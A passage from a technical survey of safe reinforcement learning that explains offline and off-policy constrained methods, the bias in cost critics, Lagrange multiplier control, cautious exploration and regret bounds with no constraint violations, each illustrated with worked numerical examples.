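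CORSDICE, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, corrects this by solving a second convex problem for the missing ratio between state frequencies. For the policy that always enters the aisle, that ratio is 10, which changes the estimate from 0.2 to the correct value of 2. In three simulated robot tasks, this correction reduced the typical error in estimated return from 91 to 21, from 88 to 26 and from 112 to 9. On a shared offline benchmark, CORSDICE was the only method in its main comparison to meet the average cost limit on every task.

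The shortcut has one safety benefit, which CORSDICE keeps. The shortcut's weights always leave at least one recorded action to imitate in each state. The original weights can all be zero in a state that the optimal policy avoids, so weighted imitation learns nothing about how to act there. A robot trained with the original weights would have no learned response if someone pushed it into the aisle.

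### Modelling the recorded behaviour

Other methods fit a generative model, a network that produces samples resembling its training data, to the recorded actions. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a variational autoencoder on the log and give more weight to actions with lower expected future cost, so codes near the centre of its normal distribution produce relatively safe actions. A second network chooses the code with the highest expected reward within a fixed distance of the centre. Widening this range gives the policy more freedom, but neither training objective includes the cost limit, so training doesn't establish which range corresponds to a limit of 10 or 20.

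DRCORL (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*) uses a diffusion model to pull a simpler policy towards the recorded behaviour. A diffusion model generates an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. This is slow to run at every decision, so DRCORL uses the model only in training. DRCORL estimates cost as the average of several trained critics plus a multiple of their disagreement.

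The main version of DRCORL has no multiplier. It maximises reward when the estimated cost is well below the limit and reduces cost when the estimate is well above it. Between these regions, it computes the direction in which each objective improves fastest. If the two directions conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and averages the results. For a reward direction of $(1,0)$ and a cost-reducing direction of $(-0.6,0.8)$, the adjusted directions are $(0.64,0.48)$ and $(0,0.8)$, and their average, $(0.32,0.64)$, improves both objectives. If the directions are exactly opposite, as they always are in the two-action problem, both adjusted directions are zero, and the policy stays where it entered the intermediate region, apart from any pull towards the recorded behaviour.

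Guo and colleagues prove that the learned policy's cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ bounds the divergence between the two policies. This bound is too loose to support their interpretation of it as a guarantee that the learned policy is at least as safe as the recorded one. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and costs of at most 1 per step, it allows an excess of about 1,400, while no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100. The bound also gives little assurance of safety if the behaviour policy was itself far over the cost limit. A separate convergence proof omits the pull towards the recorded behaviour.

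*VOCE*, by Guan, Chen and colleagues, states explicitly that a method that moves in small steps needs a safe policy within a set divergence of the current one at each update. This is its version of Slater's condition. In the two-action problem, a policy that plays A 60 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.33 from the nearest safe policy. If the permitted step is 0.1, the condition fails, even though always playing B would be safe with a wide margin. *VOCE* also deliberately underestimates rewards and overestimates costs, which guards against optimism about unfamiliar actions but shrinks the set of policies that appear safe.

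### What unsafe examples add

Kim and colleagues show that XQL, an offline method with no safety constraint, maximises reward minus a KL penalty for deviating from the recorded policy. Safe-Support Q-learning maximises the same quantity, apart from the smoothing, so its safety depends almost entirely on the assumption that the recorded behaviour was safe.

If that assumption is wrong, the learned policy can be much more dangerous than the behaviour in the data. For example, if the recorded robot takes the short aisle on 10 per cent of its runs, then with rewards of 10 and 4 and $\tau=1$, the learned policy takes it on 98 per cent. Removing the dangerous runs before training would prevent this, but only if someone can identify them.

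Filtering doesn't guarantee safety either. On the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, a policy trained by simple imitation of only the trajectories within the cost limit still exceeded the limit on 8 of 38 tasks. Imitation errors probably explain some of these failures, since a small mistake can take the policy to states that the safe runs never visited. Filtering can also discard useful experience, because a run that ended badly may contain a fast, safe stretch. Xu and colleagues argue that a good learner should be able to combine such stretches with the safe parts of other runs.

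The opposite mistake is to train a cost-based method on a log with no unsafe runs, where every recorded cost is zero. The cost critic of Le and colleagues is then trained only on zeros, so the multiplier shrinks towards zero and fitted Q iteration maximizes reward without accounting for danger. The pessimistic estimate in COptiDICE doesn't help, because reweighting zeros still gives zero. CPQ works better because it adds cost to unfamiliar actions whatever the recorded costs, and on such data it works much like Safe-Support Q-learning.

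With safe data alone, a learner can improve on the recorded behaviour by choosing the best recorded actions more often, but it can't tell which unrecorded actions are safe. Suppose a robot has always passed workers at a distance of at least 1 metre. Its log would be the same whether danger began at 0.9 metres or at 0.2 metres. One recorded incident at 0.5 metres would rule out 0.2 metres, and several safe passes at 0.7 metres would be evidence against 0.9 metres. Nobody should stage incidents with real workers to improve a dataset, but leaving out existing records of accidents and near misses prevents no harm and removes evidence about where danger begins.

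## Why do replay-based methods exceed the cost limit, and what repairs them?

Unlike a learner with a fixed log, one that can still act in the environment can correct its cost estimates through experience. If it underestimates an action's cost, it will probably try the action and observe the actual cost. But this correction comes only after the harm, and replay-based learners often keep exceeding their limit long after the first mistakes. This happens because their cost critics underestimate cost, their Lagrange multipliers adjust too slowly, and their exploration ignores cost.

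### The standard design

Most of these methods add a cost critic and a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC) or TD3, two widely used off-policy algorithms. Both train a policy network, called the actor, by shifting its actions in the direction that a critic rates more highly. SAC's actor outputs a normal distribution over actions and earns a bonus for randomness. TD3's actor outputs a single action, and the algorithm adds noise when it collects data. In the version of SAC that Liu and colleagues use as their starting point for SGPC, the actor minimises

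$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{buffer}}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min\{Q_{r,1}(s,a),\,Q_{r,2}(s,a)\}+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The two reward critics guard against overestimation. An actor that maximises a noisy estimate favours actions whose errors happen to be positive, and using the lower of two estimates offsets this. The design has only one cost critic, so costs get no such protection.

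The cost limit needs converting, because engineers usually set it for a whole episode while the critic estimates a discounted sum. For an episode of $T$ steps, Li and colleagues use

$$d=d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

which is exact if the cost is spread evenly over the episode. With 400 steps and $\gamma=0.975$, an episode limit of 10 becomes a critic limit of 1. The multiplier then rises or falls according to the critic's average over the buffer. A buffer of a million transitions holds 2,500 such episodes, many of them from policies that the learner has since replaced. Some implementations avoid this by adjusting the multiplier from the costs of recently completed episodes.

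*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) requires the policy to change much faster than the multiplier, so that it has time to adapt to each new multiplier value. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that although convergence proofs rely on a slow multiplier, it may let many unsafe policies run before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why dangerous actions look cheap

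Suppose five actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is right on average, but a learner trained to reduce cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is about 7.7 on average.

The error then spreads, because the critic uses its estimate for the next state as part of the target for the current one. If a new error of this size were added at every step, the underestimate would grow to about 230 at $\gamma=0.99$. True costs are never negative, but an ordinary network can output negative estimates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in a SAC baseline, where the cost critic's estimate fell to about −800 although the possible range was 0 to 100, and the run's reward collapsed. The remedy was to keep the estimate at or above zero. This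 prevents runaway negative values but doesn't correct underestimates that stay positive, such as an estimate of 3 for a true cost of 10.

A real actor moves its action gradually towards lower values of $\lambda Q_c$ rather than comparing five separate actions, and the bias arises only while the multiplier $\lambda$ is positive. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument from TD3 to show that these small steps also lead to underestimation.

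In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) checked the prediction by comparing the SAC cost critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke the limit. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for two on-policy methods, using 1,000 episodes each time, and also found consistent underestimation, so replay can't be the only cause. Wu and colleagues argue that replay makes the underestimation worse because the critic has to evaluate the current policy from data that older policies collected. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of replay from other causes.

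### A multiplier that reacts too late

The warehouse robot in the first section switched back and forth between its routes forever, because its multiplier fell whenever the policy was safe. Stooke and colleagues explain such cycles with control theory. Let $x$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier that would hold it exactly there. Near the solution, a simple model is

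$$\dot x=-b\,(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,x,$$

where $b$ measures how quickly the policy responds and $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size. These are the equations of a spring without friction. When the cost crosses the limit on its way down, the multiplier is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling. When the cost crosses the limit on its way up, the multiplier is at its lowest. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag of a quarter of a cycle in their training curves.

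Control engineers call the usual multiplier update integral control, because $\lambda$ is a running sum of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. The combination is known as PID control. With a proportional term of strength $K$, the model becomes

$$\ddot x+bK\,\dot x+b\eta\,x=0,$$

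and the middle term acts as friction. With $b=\eta=K=1$, each overshoot is only about 16 per cent as large as the one before.

The running sum can also grow very large if the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. An excess of 20 at each of 100 updates adds up to 2,000. If the cost then settles 5 below the limit, the sum takes another 400 updates to return to zero, and the policy is needlessly cautious in the meantime. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses this by replacing the sum with a weighted average. An average that moves 5 per cent of the way to each new excess would return to zero after about 31 updates. However, the average also fades when the cost sits exactly at the limit, and so does the penalty that was holding the cost there. A policy that would exceed the limit without a penalty can therefore settle only at a cost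 slightly above the limit.

Two recent papers change the multiplier update more radically. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates everything that disturbs the cost as a single unknown quantity and compensates for it. The plain and PID updates are special cases of its rule. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. The exact best multiplier for a fixed policy is either zero or the largest permitted value, so a tiny change in estimated cost can switch it between them. The paper's method avoids these jumps but requires a short numerical search for each new multiplier.

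Better control of the multiplier doesn't correct an underestimated cost. If the estimate is 2.3 too low, a perfectly tuned controller will hold the true cost 2.3 above the limit. Adjusting the multiplier using costs measured in real episodes removes that error, but the actor still relies on the critic to identify dangerous actions.

### Exploration that ignores cost

The third fault is that exploration noise can add cost during data collection, even if the critic is accurate and the multiplier steady. Suppose a step incurs a cost of 1 whenever its control input exceeds 1, and TD3's actor always outputs 0.9. The policy incurs no cost when tested without noise. But if the learner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 while collecting data, about 16 per cent of the inputs exceed 1, for a total cost of about 159 over 1,000 steps.

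SAC's randomness is part of the policy it trains, so its cost critic accounts for the noise. But SAC samples on both sides of its average action without favouring the safer side. Some off-policy methods explore more deliberately. Optimistic actor-critic, a method designed for problems without constraints, shifts the average action towards wherever the reward might be highest. If a robot earns more reward by going faster, this shift pushes it towards its speed limit and often past it.

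### Raising the cost estimate on purpose

An early repair, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic, 2021), replaces the expected cost with the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk. In the normal-distribution version that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) implements, the critic predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is then

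$$\mu+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable. For the worst 10 per cent, the factor on $\sigma$ is about 1.75, so a policy with a mean cost of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 has a score of 15.

Real cost distributions are often far from normal. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) use a maze with a short path that usually costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present. If the guard appears in 10 per cent of episodes, the worst 5 per cent have an average cost of 20, but the formula that assumes a normal distribution gives 14.9. Later versions of WCSAC learn the quantiles of the cost distribution instead of assuming it is normal.

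WCSAC protects against bad outcomes caused by randomness in the environment, but not against error in the critic. A critic trained on too little data can underestimate the worst outcomes as easily as the average outcome. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds that WCSAC sets its multiplier from the critic's estimate, so an early underestimate leaves the penalty too weak.

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method of Wu and colleagues, measures the critic's own uncertainty. It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, usually four or six of them, and uses

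$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean of the critics}+k\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

In the five-action example, averaging four critics with independent errors raises the lowest estimate from about 7.7 to 8.8. Adding half a standard deviation ($k=0.5$), CAL's usual setting, raises it to about 9.6. Adding two standard deviations ($k=2$) would raise it to about 11, above the true cost.

The critics learn from the same records, so their errors are correlated. If the buffer contains no costs from some region, all the critics may predict that the region is safe, and their standard deviation then adds little to the cost estimate. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in a task where costs were rare, where their supposed upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training.

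CAL's other component deals with the multiplier. It adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which amounts to replacing $\lambda$ in the actor's update with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+c\,(\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}-d)\big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the penalty strength, not a cost. With $\lambda=2$, $c=10$ and $d=1$, the actor's multiplier immediately becomes 3 if the estimated cost is 1.1, 1 if it is 0.9, and 0 if it is 0.8. With a single constraint, this adjustment has the same effect on the policy as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term with strength $c$. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the augmented Lagrangian with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. It trains the network by regression because ordinary gradient ascent on the multipliers was less stable.

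Wu and colleagues expect CAL's two components to reinforce each other. As the policy stabilises, it collects more data around one kind of behaviour, the critics' estimates for that behaviour converge, and the added safety margin shrinks, so the policy can move closer to the true limit. In their tests, the differences between the critics' estimates did shrink during training, and the bound approached the true cost.

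Their theorem covers only whether the policy and multiplier settle. They define an "energy" from how fast the two are changing, and prove that it falls near a local optimum if $c$ is large enough. The proof assumes continuous time, a positive multiplier whenever the constraint is binding, and a curvature condition at the optimum. This optimum is for the estimated cost, so if all the critics are wrong in the same way, the policy can settle smoothly with a true cost above the limit.

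CAL also updates its networks about 20 times per environment step. Wu and colleagues used a robot's speed as the cost, which gives information at every step. Li and colleagues used a cost of 1 above a speed threshold and 0 below it, and found that frequent updates soon made the policy too cautious, so they reduced CAL to one update per step in their comparison.

### A memory of dangerous states

An ensemble adds caution wherever its critics disagree. MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), the method of Gao and colleagues, adds it near places where something has already gone wrong. Its memory stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, each compressed by a random projection into a shorter list of numbers. For a new state, the method finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

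$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2+0.001}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. If all ten neighbours are 0.01 away, the extra cost is about 3. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The method rescales these values, multiplies them by a weight $\beta$ and adds them to the real cost in the critic's target.

The weight keeps the correction from growing too large. It rises if the critic's last estimate was too low and falls if the estimate was too high:

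$$\beta_{n+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta_n-\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big\}.$$

$\alpha$ is the critic's step size, and $\epsilon_n$ is its estimate minus the true optimal value. The true value is unknown, so Gao and colleagues substitute the discounted cost of fresh runs of the current policy. The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade as updates accumulate, so that the critic can converge to the real cost. But the extra cost fades even if the critic is still underestimating.

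The convergence theorem assumes a finite problem, a table in place of a network, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. The last of these is an awkward condition for a safety method, since it includes every dangerous pair. A separate theorem limits how unsafe one update can make the policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$I$ is the expected total of the weighted extra costs, $\varphi$ is the largest permitted KL divergence from the previous policy, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the policy change can raise the expected cost of a single decision. The extra cost thus works like the tightened limits discussed earlier and requires a safe policy with enough margin to meet the tighter limit. The remaining term can be large, allowing an excess of 14 when $\gamma=0.99$, $\varphi=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The theorem also assumes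 that the cost values in the update are exact, although MICE is designed to address errors in those values.

Gao and colleagues built MICE for on-policy learning. They implemented it in a trust-region method and a PID-Lagrangian method, where each update stays close to the policy that filled the memory. Li and colleagues think the idea could carry over to off-policy learning in principle. The memory should transfer easily, since a state where a robot hit a wall remains dangerous whichever policy reaches it. The bias correction is harder to transfer because it needs fresh runs of the current policy, and the main reason to use replay is to avoid collecting fresh data.

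The memory also starts empty, so the agent must enter a dangerous state before learning to avoid the area around it. For fields such as driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records of unsafe states.

### Exploring without raising the cost

A more cautious critic can make the agent explore too little. In the guarded maze, the long path has a fixed cost of 4 and the limit is 5, so a risk-averse agent should take it. WCSAC often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which the agent never corrected because it never explored the path enough.

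Their method, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), trains the target policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a different behaviour policy. It takes the target policy's average action and shifts it in the direction that most improves

$$\hat Q_r^{\text{upper}}-\bar\lambda\,\hat Q_c^{\text{lower}},\qquad \bar\lambda=\max\{0,\ \lambda-(d-\hat Q_c^{\text{lower}})\}.$$

The upper estimate of reward and the lower estimate of cost both come from disagreement within groups of critics, and a cap on the KL divergence limits the size of the shift. ORAC uses a low cost estimate for uncertain actions, whereas CAL uses a high one. The low estimate helps ORAC find safe paths that looked dangerous, but it also leads the agent into places that are dangerous. If $\lambda=2$ and $d=5$, a cost estimate of 4 lowers the weight on cost to 1, and an estimate of 7 raises it to 4. Because the formula subtracts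 an amount of cost from a weight per unit of cost, measuring costs in different units changes the exploration.

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, is meant to produce a safe policy at deployment but does not guarantee safe exploration. Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) to apply the cost limit during exploration as well.

COX-Q first chooses a direction in which to change the action. The direction $g_r$ raises the upper estimate of reward fastest, and $g_c$ raises the lower estimate of cost fastest. If the estimated cost at the current state and action is within the limit, exploration follows $g_r$ alone according to the paper's text, although the pseudo-code also subtracts $\lambda g_c$. If the estimate is above the limit, COX-Q starts from $g_r-\lambda g_c$ and adjusts it as little as possible so that the step doesn't lower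 the reward or raise the cost.

For example, let $g_r=(1,0)$, $g_c=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, with equal noise in both components of the action. The starting direction is $(0.7,-0.4)$, which would still raise the cost slightly. Removing the part along $g_c$ gives $(0.64,-0.48)$, which raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged to first order. With $\lambda=3$, the starting direction is $(-0.8,-2.4)$, which would lower the reward, and removing the part along $g_r$ gives $(0,-2.4)$. DRCORL, in the last section, combined directions in a similar way when updating the policy, whereas COX-Q does so when choosing which action to try.

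As with DRCORL, the corrected direction is zero if reward and cost rise in exactly the same direction. This always happens when the action is a single number, such as a throttle setting, and increasing it raises both reward and cost. The learner then explores using only the target policy's action and noise, with no push toward lower cost.

COX-Q then chooses a step length. Let $s$ be the rise in estimated mean cost per unit of step. If the cost falls along the chosen direction, the agent takes the longest step it is allowed. If the cost rises and is already over the limit, the agent doesn't step at all. Otherwise it goes no further than

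$$\frac{d-\hat Q_c^{\text{mean}}}{s}.$$

With a limit of 1, an estimate of 0.9 and $s=0.2$, the longest step is 0.5. The calculation assumes that cost changes linearly with step length, so it is reliable only for short steps. COX-Q also compares recently collected costs with the limit and reduces the longest allowed step if they have been too high.

COX-Q's critics predict quantiles of the cost distribution. The method pools the quantiles from all its cost critics and discards some of the lowest before computing the training target. If the pooled values were the whole numbers from 1 to 10, discarding the lowest two would raise their average from 5.5 to 6.5. For reward, it discards the highest values instead. This counters the underestimation of cost and the overestimation of reward, but it can discard accurate values too. In navigation tasks with rare rewards and costs, Li and colleagues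 turned the truncation off because it could slow learning, and used a WCSAC-style estimate instead.

The theory behind the direction and step length assumes normally distributed actions and accurate value estimates, particularly for cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't effectively control costs during data collection when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. In their navigation tests, the critics underestimated cost at first, and both training and test costs exceeded the limit. The exploration rule made little difference there, and they conclude that this underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. They also warn that pooling the quantiles can make the critics too similar, so their disagreement becomes a poorer measure of uncertainty.

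### A nearby safer action

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint) changes how the actor learns without changing exploration. Liu and colleagues designed it to address the cycle in which a safe policy becomes unsafe again as its multiplier falls. They suggest that reward critics may add to the problem, because a critic that has learned mostly from unsafe behaviour may be unreliable once the policy becomes safe.

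For each state in a training batch, the method looks for a small correction $\Delta a$ to the actor's action $a$. It draws 15 or 63 random corrections, adds the option of no correction, and picks the one that minimises

$$0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-d\}.$$

Suppose the limit is 2.5 and the actor's own action has an estimated cost of 3.1, for a score of 0.6. A correction of size 0.2 lowers the estimate to 2.7 and scores 0.22. A correction of size 0.5 lowers it to 2.5 and scores 0.05, so the method picks the larger correction because its score is lower. If the original action is within the limit, the best choice is no correction.

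SGPC then constrains the average size of the correction to be zero, using a separate multiplier $\mu$. In the actor's loss, $\mu$ pulls the actor's action towards the corrected one. Unlike $\lambda$, $\mu$ never falls. It grows while SGPC is finding corrections and otherwise stays constant. The pull therefore disappears when the policy is safe, but returns at full strength if the policy drifts over the cost limit and SGPC finds a safer action nearby. The final loss weights this guided loss and the ordinary one equally.

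Liu and colleagues assume an ideal guiding policy that knows the true cost of every action. Under that assumption, they prove that any policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original one. They also prove that the best policy for the original problem is still the best for the new one if it meets the new constraint.

That condition can fail because the new constraint applies to each action separately, whereas the original limit applies to an average. If the guiding policy can propose the long way as a correction, it will do so whenever the warehouse robot picks the short aisle, so the robot's optimal coin-tossing policy violates the new constraint. The robot must then always take the long way, as with CPQ in the last section.

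In practice the guiding policy searches for actions with the lowest cost estimate from the learned critic, so it again favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The effect is probably smaller than in the five-action example, because the candidates lie close together and share much of their error. To reduce this shared error, Liu and colleagues subtract from the critic's estimates the difference between their average and the average discounted cost of recent episodes. This works if the critic's error is about the same everywhere. If the critic is 1 too low in half the states and 1 too high in the other half, the average difference is zero and the method corrects nothing. The two averages also cover different states, and Liu and colleagues call the adjustment a heuristic.

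### Before the critic has learned anything

In SGPC, the agent carries out the actor's original action rather than the corrected one, so a new policy still makes mistakes while it learns from them. COX-Q changes the actions that the agent carries out, but these changes depend on a cost critic that starts with random weights. CAL's ensemble disagreement and MICE's memory also become informative only after the agent has collected relevant data.

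The penalty usually starts small as well. In the navigation tests of Li and colleagues, the multiplier starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.0005. If the estimated excess cost stayed at 1, raising the multiplier to 1 would take about 2,000 plain gradient steps. Starting with a large multiplier wouldn't solve the problem, because the actor would then be trained mainly to minimise the output of an untrained network.

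None of these methods starts with a known safe policy, and none guarantees safety during early training. They are meant to reduce violations and produce a safe final policy. A strictly safe controller could collect the first data, and an off-policy learner could train on those data directly. This would keep the first episodes safe, but the cost critic would see few examples of danger, as with the safe logs in the last section. The critic would therefore still be unreliable when the learner first took over from the controller.

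## Can the constraint hold in every episode of learning?

Without a safe policy to start from, a learner may exceed the cost limit in its first episode. For example, in the two-action problem with a limit of 0.2, the learner may not know which action has a cost of 1 and which has none. If it plays A with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ in one case and $1-p$ in the other. One of these is at least 0.5, so every choice of $p$ breaks the limit in at least one case.

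Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, conclude that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations requires further assumptions, because a learner can't know an action is unsafe until it has tried it. However, a learner can occasionally take a dangerous action without breaking a limit on expected cost if the rest of its behaviour is safe enough to compensate. To do this, it has to know some behaviour that is safe enough.

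The usual extra assumption is therefore that the learner has a strictly safe policy it can run. The aim is to ensure, with high probability, that the expected cost of the policy used in every episode stays within the limit, while regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Regret is the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the start.

### Moving outwards from a safe policy

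Liu and colleagues (2021) designed the OptPess-LP algorithm for learners that have such a policy. It works on problems small enough to store as tables. Each episode has $H$ steps, and each step has a cost of at most 1. Before every episode, the algorithm does the following.

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities by counting, using the data from all earlier episodes, whichever policies collected them.
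2. It adds an allowance to each estimated cost that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits. The allowance also covers errors in the transition probabilities, so with high probability a policy's pessimistic cost is at least its true cost.
3. It adds a larger allowance to each estimated reward, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive.
4. If the safe policy's pessimistic cost is at or above the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the algorithm runs the safe policy again.
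5. Otherwise it solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and runs that policy.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the safe policy's expected cost is 6. At first, there is so little data that the safe policy's pessimistic cost may be 15, and the algorithm can't certify any policy from its estimates. It runs the safe policy because that policy is known in advance to be safe. As the counts grow, the pessimistic cost falls towards 6, and once it is below 8, the algorithm switches to policies chosen from its estimates.

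Switching at the midpoint leaves room to try other policies. If the safe policy's pessimistic cost is 8 and the optimal policy's is 14, a mixture that gives the optimal policy a one-third share has a pessimistic cost of 10, which just meets the limit. If the algorithm switched at 9.9, that share could be only about 2 per cent. As the learner runs such mixtures, it collects data on their actions, which shrinks the allowances and expands the set of certified policies.

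The reward allowance has to make up for this caution. The optimal policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, so the proof requires the certified mixture to look at least as good as the optimal policy. The reward allowance must therefore be $1+4H/\xi$ times the cost allowance, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\xi$ is the safe policy's margin. With 20 steps, the factor is 21 for a margin of 4 and 201 for a margin of 0.4. With the larger factor, the learner spends far more time trying actions only because they are unfamiliar.

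With high probability, OptPess-LP never violates the constraint in $K$ episodes, and apart from logarithmic factors its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK}\;+\;\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\xi,\xi^2\}}.$$

The leading term's average per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples and doubles when the margin halves. The other term comes largely from the episodes that run only the safe policy, which number at most about $H^4S^3A/\min\{\xi,\xi^2\}$. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 4, the bound is 160 million episodes. It is a worst-case bound and omits constants, but it shows how cautious the allowances are.

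The midpoint rule uses the safe policy's exact expected cost, which an engineer rarely knows. Liu and colleagues show that the algorithm can work without that value.

### Getting more from the same baseline

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce the cost allowance while keeping the guarantee. An error in a transition probability matters only if the possible next states differ in future cost. Earlier methods allowed for a difference as large as $H$ at every step. But total cost can't exceed $H$, so the differences can't all be large in the same episode. Earlier work bounded the sum of the variances of future cost over an episode by $H^3$, and Yu and colleagues prove that the sum is at most $2H^2$.

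Their algorithm, DOPE+, therefore has a leading regret term of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$, which in the example above is about 14 times smaller than for OptPess-LP. The initial phase shrinks to about $H^3S^2A/\xi^2$ episodes, which is 200,000 in the example instead of 160 million. Both episode counts leave out constants, and one part of the DOPE+ allowance contains a factor of 10,000, so neither count predicts how long a real run would take. If the margin is a fixed share of $H$, the regret is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of a lower bound that holds even without constraints.

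These methods solve a linear programme with variables for every state, action and step, which rules out problems with very many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) achieves zero violation and regret of order $\sqrt K$ when rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, and its computation does not depend on the number of states. Its algorithm returns to the safe policy whenever its estimate of that policy's safety is too uncertain, instead of running the policy for a fixed opening period. For a one-step version of the problem, the paper proves that the number of times this happens grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

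All of these bounds depend on the margin of the policy the learner already has, although a much safer one may exist. For example, a hospital's current protocol might barely meet its limit on side effects, while an unknown variation would stay far below it. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, first look for the safer policy and then use it as the baseline.

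Their algorithm, MA-OPS, explores by tossing a coin before each episode. If the candidate policy's pessimistic cost $w$ is above the limit $d$, the learner runs the safe policy $\pi_0$ with probability

$$\frac{w-d}{w-J_c(\pi_0)}$$

and the candidate otherwise. For a limit of 10, a safe cost of 6 and a candidate with $w=14$, this is $4/8$, so each policy runs half the time and the expected cost is at most 10. The learner can thus collect data about a candidate before it knows whether the candidate is safe.

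During the search, the candidate is always the policy that might have the largest margin, given the uncertainty. The search ends when the learner can certify a policy with at least half the largest margin that still seems possible. Let $\xi$ now be the margin of the policy the learner started with and $\xi_{\max}$ the largest margin that any policy attains. Looking only at the margins and the number of episodes, the regret is of order

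$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\xi_{\max}}+\frac{1}{\xi\,\xi_{\max}}.$$

With $\xi=0.01$, $\xi_{\max}=0.1$ and a million episodes, the two terms add up to 11,000. For an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt K/\xi$, the corresponding figure is 100,000. The guarantee holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. The second term arises, for example, when one untried action is far inside the limit, another is outside it, and the learner has no indication which is which. A policy that is safe either way can give the two actions a total probability of only about $\xi/\xi_{\max}$. Each try yields information proportional to $\xi_{\max}^2$, so an episode yields about $\xi\,\xi_{\max}$ on average. The learner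 therefore needs about $1/(\xi\,\xi_{\max})$ episodes to tell the actions apart, and it mostly runs its poor baseline until then.

### An average within each episode

"Zero violation" in these theorems refers to expected cost. The coin toss in MA-OPS keeps the expected cost at or below the limit of 10, but when the coin selects the candidate, the machine runs a policy whose own expected cost may be 14. An operator who sees that result knows before the episode starts that its expected cost may exceed the limit.

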